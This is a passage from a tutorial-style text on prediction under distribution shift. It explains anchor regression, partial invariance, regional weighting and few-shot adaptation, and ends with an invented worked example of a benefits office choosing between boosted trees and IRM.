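If the weights depend only on the inputs, as in covariate shift, they cancel and the chance stays the same. If they also depend on the outcome, both the chance and the best prediction can change. Suppose a household has a 60% chance of receiving a benefit in the old place, and households that don't receive it count double in the new one. The chance falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%, so the best yes-or-no prediction changes from yes to no. An office that kept predicting yes would be wrong for 57% of such households, compared with 43% if it switched to no.

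The premise is also very weak without a limit on the weights, because any two places where the same combinations of inputs and outcomes occur are positive reweightings of each other. This includes California and Puerto Rico, where most of the loss of accuracy came from concept shift. So the argument explains the success of ordinary models only where covariate shift dominates.

The damage to accuracy is limited, though, when outcomes are fairly predictable. With negatives counted double, the best prediction changes only for households whose old chance was between 50% and 67%. A household whose chance was 90% now has an 82% chance, so its prediction stays the same. Accuracy may therefore change little even when all the probabilities are wrong, but those errors still matter to an office that uses the probabilities directly.

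If the weights depend on the outcome alone, the office can correct the probabilities using only the new region's overall share of positive cases, which it might get from the benefit agency's accounts. It divides the new region's overall odds by the old ones and multiplies every household's odds by the result. In the example this factor is 0.5, which lowers odds of 1.5 to 0.75, or a chance of 43%. The correction is wrong if the new region also has different eligibility rules for some kinds of household.

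### Protecting against shifts of limited size

IRM tries to protect against any change in a spurious feature, however large. *Anchor regression*, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues proposed in 2021, protects a linear model against changes up to a size that the user chooses. It uses an *anchor* $A$, a variable such as the region that shifts the other variables. With all variables measured from their pooled averages, the coefficients are

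$$b_\gamma = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big((I-P_A)(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_A(Y-X^\top b)\big)^2\Big]$$

$P_A$ replaces each prediction error with the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict, and $I$ leaves the error unchanged. If the anchor is yes-or-no columns for the regions, that part is the region's average error. The first term then measures how much errors vary within regions, and the second measures how far the regional averages are from zero.

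With $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is ERM. A larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on the regional averages. For linear systems in which the anchor adds a constant to the variables, the solution minimises the worst error over all shifts that are in the same directions as the training shifts and up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as large.

Take schooling, income and rent again, with all noise variances equal to 1. Suppose rents are one unit above what incomes would suggest in one training region and one unit below in the other. Anchor regression then puts a weight of $1/(2+\gamma)$ on rent and the rest on schooling. The table gives the mean squared error in new regions where rents are out of line by different amounts:

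| $\gamma$ | Weight on rent | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ERM) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| No upper limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 4$, the model has the lowest possible error at a shift of 2, twice the training shift. It has lower error than ERM when the shift exceeds about 1.4 and, for shifts below about 3.2, lower error than the rule that ignores rent.

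The method is easy to run. The office adds $\sqrt{\gamma}-1$ times the regional average to each household's value of every variable, including the outcome, and then fits an ordinary regression. The office can choose $\gamma$ by leaving out one region at a time and testing how well the model fitted on the others predicts it.

Anchor regression responds only to differences in regional averages. In the original worked example, where the regions differ in the amount of noise and every average is zero, it returns the ERM rule for every $\gamma$. It does the same when schooling has different effects in two regions with the same average schooling. This is an advantage over IRM in the second case, because IRM discards schooling at large penalty weights. A large $\gamma$ can still give misleading results if an unrecorded cause, such as strong demand for labour, raises incomes in the regions with more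 schooling. The estimated effect of schooling would then account for the whole difference in income between regions.

#### Partial invariance

Another compromise is to require invariance across only some of the regions. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one cause of the outcome raises it in some environments and lowers it by the same amount in others. IRM across all the environments discards that cause, but IRM across a group of environments where it acts in the same direction can keep it, while still discarding variables that the outcome affects.

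The proposed method has two versions. The *partitioned* version trains only on the chosen environments. The *conditioned* version minimises the error over all the environments but applies the invariance penalty only to the chosen ones, so it wastes less data. Both require a measure of how similar each environment is to the new one. Without it, the number of groups to consider grows exponentially with the number of environments.

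Their test closest to the office's task predicts house prices from 32 numerical features. The environments are the decades in which the houses were built, and the test houses date from 1970 to 2010. These are mean squared errors on standardised prices:

| Method | Decades used | Average error | Worst test decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
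| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| Partial invariance, partitioned | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |
| Partial invariance, conditioned | All, with the penalty on 1930–1970 | 0.490 | 1.035 |

Most of the improvement in average error came from leaving out the oldest houses, which helped ERM too. Compared with ERM trained on the same decades, the penalty lowered the average error by only 0.004, less than the standard deviation between runs. It lowered the error in the worst decade by 0.09, but there were only four test decades. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that ERM would probably beat both IRM and partial invariance in the simplified setting of their main theorem, where every input is a cause. An office that knows which regions resemble the new one should therefore first try ERM on those regions alone.

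### Weighting the training regions

All the methods so far assume that something stays fixed, at least among similar regions. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2025) instead assumes that many small random changes affect every part of the data. It divides the target population into many small cells of households with similar inputs and outcomes. In each training region, a random factor makes every cell slightly more or less common than in the target. Because the cells include the outcome, p(y|x) changes as well as p(x), and there may be no invariant representation for IRM to find.

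In this model, the expected outcome drifts more for small groups. If outcomes are equally variable, the average for a group that makes up 1% of households typically changes ten times as much as the average for the whole population. A model of rare occupations will therefore transfer worse than a model of common ones, even if the regions don't differ systematically.

The remedy is to train one model on all the regions but give each region its own weight $\beta_k$. The expected extra error in the new region is proportional to $\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta$, where the matrix $\Sigma$ measures how far each training region deviates from the new one and how correlated those deviations are. If two regions deviate independently, with variances of 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give a value of 0.8. Using only the more similar region gives 1, and equal weights give 1.25. So a less similar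 region can still help if its weight is small enough.

The office cannot observe how outcomes deviate, but the model implies that the same $\Sigma$ governs the averages of all variables, including the inputs. It can therefore choose the weights that best reproduce the new region's input averages:

$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_{\beta \ge 0,\ \sum_k \beta_k = 1}\ \sum_{\ell}\Big(\bar\phi_\ell^{\,new} - \sum_k \beta_k\,\bar\phi_\ell^{\,k}\Big)^2$$

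Each $\bar\phi_\ell$ is the average of one function of the inputs, such as the share of people in a certain occupation. If 10% of workers in the new region are farmers, compared with 5% in region A and 20% in region B, matching this occupation alone would require a weight of one third on B. With many occupations, the weights are chosen by least squares to match all the shares as closely as possible. The procedure resembles a regression in which each row is an occupation and each column a region, so it provides standard errors for the weights and plots for checking the model.

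Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the method on the logarithm of income in US census data. They started with a limited sample from California, gradually added data from Puerto Rico, and predicted incomes in each of the other states with XGBoost. They used about 500 occupation shares to set the regional weights for California and Puerto Rico. For Texas, the first Puerto Rican data lowered the error under every weighting method. As they added more, the error rose again with equal weights and with *importance weights*, which favour individual cases whose inputs resemble the target's, but stayed low with regional weights. For Washington state, adding Puerto Rican data increased the error from the start with equal weights and importance weights, while the new method gave Puerto Rico a regional weight close to zero. The remaining states followed one of these two patterns.

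This is encouraging because it uses real concept shift and no outcomes from the target. But it is an easy case, since one of the two sources, Puerto Rico, is very unlike most states. An analyst could have avoided most of the damage for Washington by leaving Puerto Rico out. With ten fairly similar regions, the weights may make less difference. The method also cannot detect a change that affects only the outcome, such as a new eligibility rule, because the change would not show up in the inputs.

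#### When some of the shift is systematic

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) presents a method that allows some inputs to shift systematically and treats the remaining differences as random. If an office knows that the new region's population is much older, the method reweights households to correct for age but not for every small difference in the other columns. It estimates a region's average outcome rather than each household's, so it suits an office that needs only a regional rate.

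For purely random shifts, the method predicts outcomes for households in both regions and averages the two sets of predictions, with a correction for the model's errors in the old region. The best weight on the old region's predictions is

$$\alpha = \frac{1/n_t}{1/n_s + \delta^2 + 1/n_t}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of households in the old and new regions and $\delta^2$ measures the strength of the random shift. With 3,000 households in each and $\delta^2 = 0.001$, the weight is 0.2. With only 300 households from the new region, it rises to 0.71, because their average inputs are then less certain. The margin of error includes $\delta^2$ too, so it doesn't shrink to zero however large the surveys are.

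In tests on pairs of US states, Jin and Rothenhäusler estimated the share of people who earn more than 50,000 dollars. Their methods had smaller errors than two standard reweighting methods, especially for Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee. However, for several states, including California and New York, their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. They suggest that outcomes may shift more than inputs do, which would make an estimate of $\delta^2$ from the inputs too small.

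### Using a few labelled cases from the new region

Outcomes from even a few households in the new region provide information that no amount of data from elsewhere can. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (June 2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues worked out how many households are enough to choose between linear regressions, each trained in the old places on a different subset of the columns.

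Their example has two causes of the outcome, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two effects, $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4$$

All the noise terms have variance 1. In the new place, an extra amount $t$ raises $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, but $X_4$ keeps the same relation to the outcome. With unlimited training data, the mean squared errors are:

| Columns in the model | Error in the new place | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ | $t = 3$ |
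|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | $1/3 + t^2/9$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| The causes and $X_4$ | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model with all four columns is best until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and the model without $X_3$ is best after that. IRM cannot be used to make this choice if the training places differ only in the level of $X_1$, because the regression on all four columns is then optimal in each training place and IRM returns the same model as ERM.

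Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of labelled cases needed to choose between two models grows as $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors in the new place. They also proved that no procedure can do better in general. For the first two models in the table, $1/\Delta$ is 18 at $t = 1$ and 1.2 at $t = 3$, apart from a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Picking the model with the lower error on the labelled cases may require a number of cases that grows as $1/\Delta^2$, which is 324 at $t = 1$. Large shifts are therefore easy to detect, and when the difference is very small, the wrong choice adds little error.

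The procedure divides the labelled cases into two halves. It fits a regression from scratch on the first half and rejects every candidate whose predictions are too far from that regression's. If no candidates remain, it uses the new regression. Otherwise it uses the second half to combine the remaining candidates, drops those that differ too much from the combination, and repeats. This protects the office from using a model much worse than one fitted to the new cases alone.

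In simulations of the example, four labelled cases were too few at medium shifts, and eight worked much better. At large shifts, the procedure found the right model even when it used no causal knowledge and started from all 16 subsets of columns. Causal knowledge helped mainly at medium shifts, because it shortened the list of candidates and left fewer bad ones to reject.

The guarantee also requires a minimum number of labelled cases that grows at least as fast as $d\log(d/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the number of columns and $\alpha$ is the probability of failure. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 190 for 30 columns and 2,500 for 284, again apart from a constant. The real data came from a laboratory device with lights and sensors and from gene measurements, not from surveys. On the lights data, the pooled regression had the largest error in the new setting, followed by anchor regression and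 ICP. The new procedure did well with few labelled cases.

#### Language-model embeddings

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested adaptation on census data. They wrote each person's record as short sentences giving the name and value of every column. A language model turned these sentences into an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text's meaning. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from one state and adjusted it with 32 labelled cases from another. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for some of the variables missing from the survey.

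They covered 2,550 pairs of states for each of three outcomes, or 7,650 in all, and trained on 20,000 cases from the first state. The score was the *macro F1*, which gives the two outcomes equal importance. The table gives the share of pairs in which the embedding method did best, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than one point:

| Outcome | Embeddings without adaptation | Embeddings adapted with 32 cases |
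|---|---|---|
| Income above 50,000 dollars | 85% | 86% |
| Moving home | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

Adaptation helped most where concept shift was strongest. For public health insurance, it raised the score by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest concept shift. In those 500 pairs, the adapted model beat XGBoost by 2.2 points. For income, using the 32 cases for adaptation was only slightly better than using them to choose the settings.

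The shares in the table overstate how often the method matters, because they leave out the pairs in which the best methods were nearly tied. Every method also used another 32 labelled cases from the new state to choose its settings, so even the "without adaptation" column depends on some outcomes from that state. Zeng and colleagues did not test IRM, but their results show that a few dozen labelled cases can be worth collecting, especially when the office expects the relation between inputs and outcome to change a lot.

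### A worked decision

In an invented example, an office wants to predict which eligible households will fail to claim a heating allowance, so that advisers can visit them. It has surveys of 3,000 eligible households in each of ten regions, with 30 columns and a record of who claims. For an eleventh region, it has the same columns but no record of claims. The advisers need probabilities, so the office scores predictions by the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a claim and the outcome (1 for a claim, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better.

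The office begins with four checks:

1. It asks whether the eleventh region has different rules or a different application form. If so, it adds a column for them, provided the ten regions vary in this respect.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish households in the eleventh region from those in the other ten. Households unlike any in the surveys need separate treatment, because every model is guessing about them.
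3. It fits a separate model in each region and compares predicted with actual claims by region, as described earlier. Suppose the number of visits to a benefits office predicts claims strongly in some regions and weakly in others. Some regions require claimants to attend an interview, so the visits are partly an effect of claiming.
4. It leaves out each region in turn, trains every candidate on the other nine and scores it on the one left out.

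The fourth check must include the choice of $\lambda$. For each region left out, the office tries 20 combinations of settings and scores each combination by leaving out the remaining nine regions one at a time. That takes 1,800 trial models for IRM, which is feasible for a small network. If the office instead chose $\lambda$ by how well it scored on the region left out, the comparison would favour IRM.

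Here are two invented sets of results. Each cell gives the average score over the ten regions, then the score in the worst one:

| Model | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| The pooled claim rate for everyone | 0.245 / 0.262 | 0.245 / 0.262 |
| Boosted trees, all columns | 0.181 / 0.196 | 0.198 / 0.251 |
| Boosted trees, weighted regions | 0.180 / 0.195 | 0.196 / 0.243 |
| Boosted trees without office visits | 0.186 / 0.199 | 0.195 / 0.238 |
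| Neural network with λ = 0 | 0.183 / 0.198 | 0.199 / 0.254 |
| The same network with IRM | 0.188 / 0.203 | 0.187 / 0.206 |
| Boosted trees trained in the region left out | 0.174 / 0.189 | 0.174 / 0.189 |

Given result A, the office should use the boosted trees. They score only 0.007 worse than trees trained in the region itself, so even a perfect method for new places could improve on them very little. IRM makes the predictions worse, and so does leaving out office visits, even though the visits are an unstable predictor.

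Result B could justify IRM. The trees now lose 0.024 on average and are almost useless in the worst region. IRM must beat the best simpler model, here the trees without office visits, which score 0.195. Beating the network with λ = 0 would show that the penalty helps that network, but not that the office should use IRM. IRM's score of 0.187 closes about two fifths of the gap between the best simpler model and the trees trained locally.

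An average over ten regions can still depend mostly on one or two of them. The office could also require IRM to beat the best simpler model in at least nine of the ten. If the two models were equally good and the regions independent, IRM would meet this requirement by chance about 1% of the time. The true probability is somewhat different because the regions share most of their training data. The office should also look at which regions gain. If IRM helps only where claimants must attend interviews, and the eleventh region has no interviews, the case for using IRM there is weak.

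Before relying on either model, the office could survey 400 households in the eleventh region. That would measure the overall claim rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to correct predictions that are much too high or too low everywhere. The survey could not reliably detect a small difference in accuracy between the models. If their squared errors typically differ by 0.1 per household, the average difference has a standard error of 0.005, so an advantage of 0.008 could easily be chance. But the survey would detect a gap like the one in the worst region of result B, where the trees without office visits trail IRM by 0.032, more than six standard errors. In result B, the office should use IRM if the survey shows a gap of that size, and the trees without office visits if IRM is clearly worse. If the survey shows no clear difference, the results from the ten regions still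 favour IRM.
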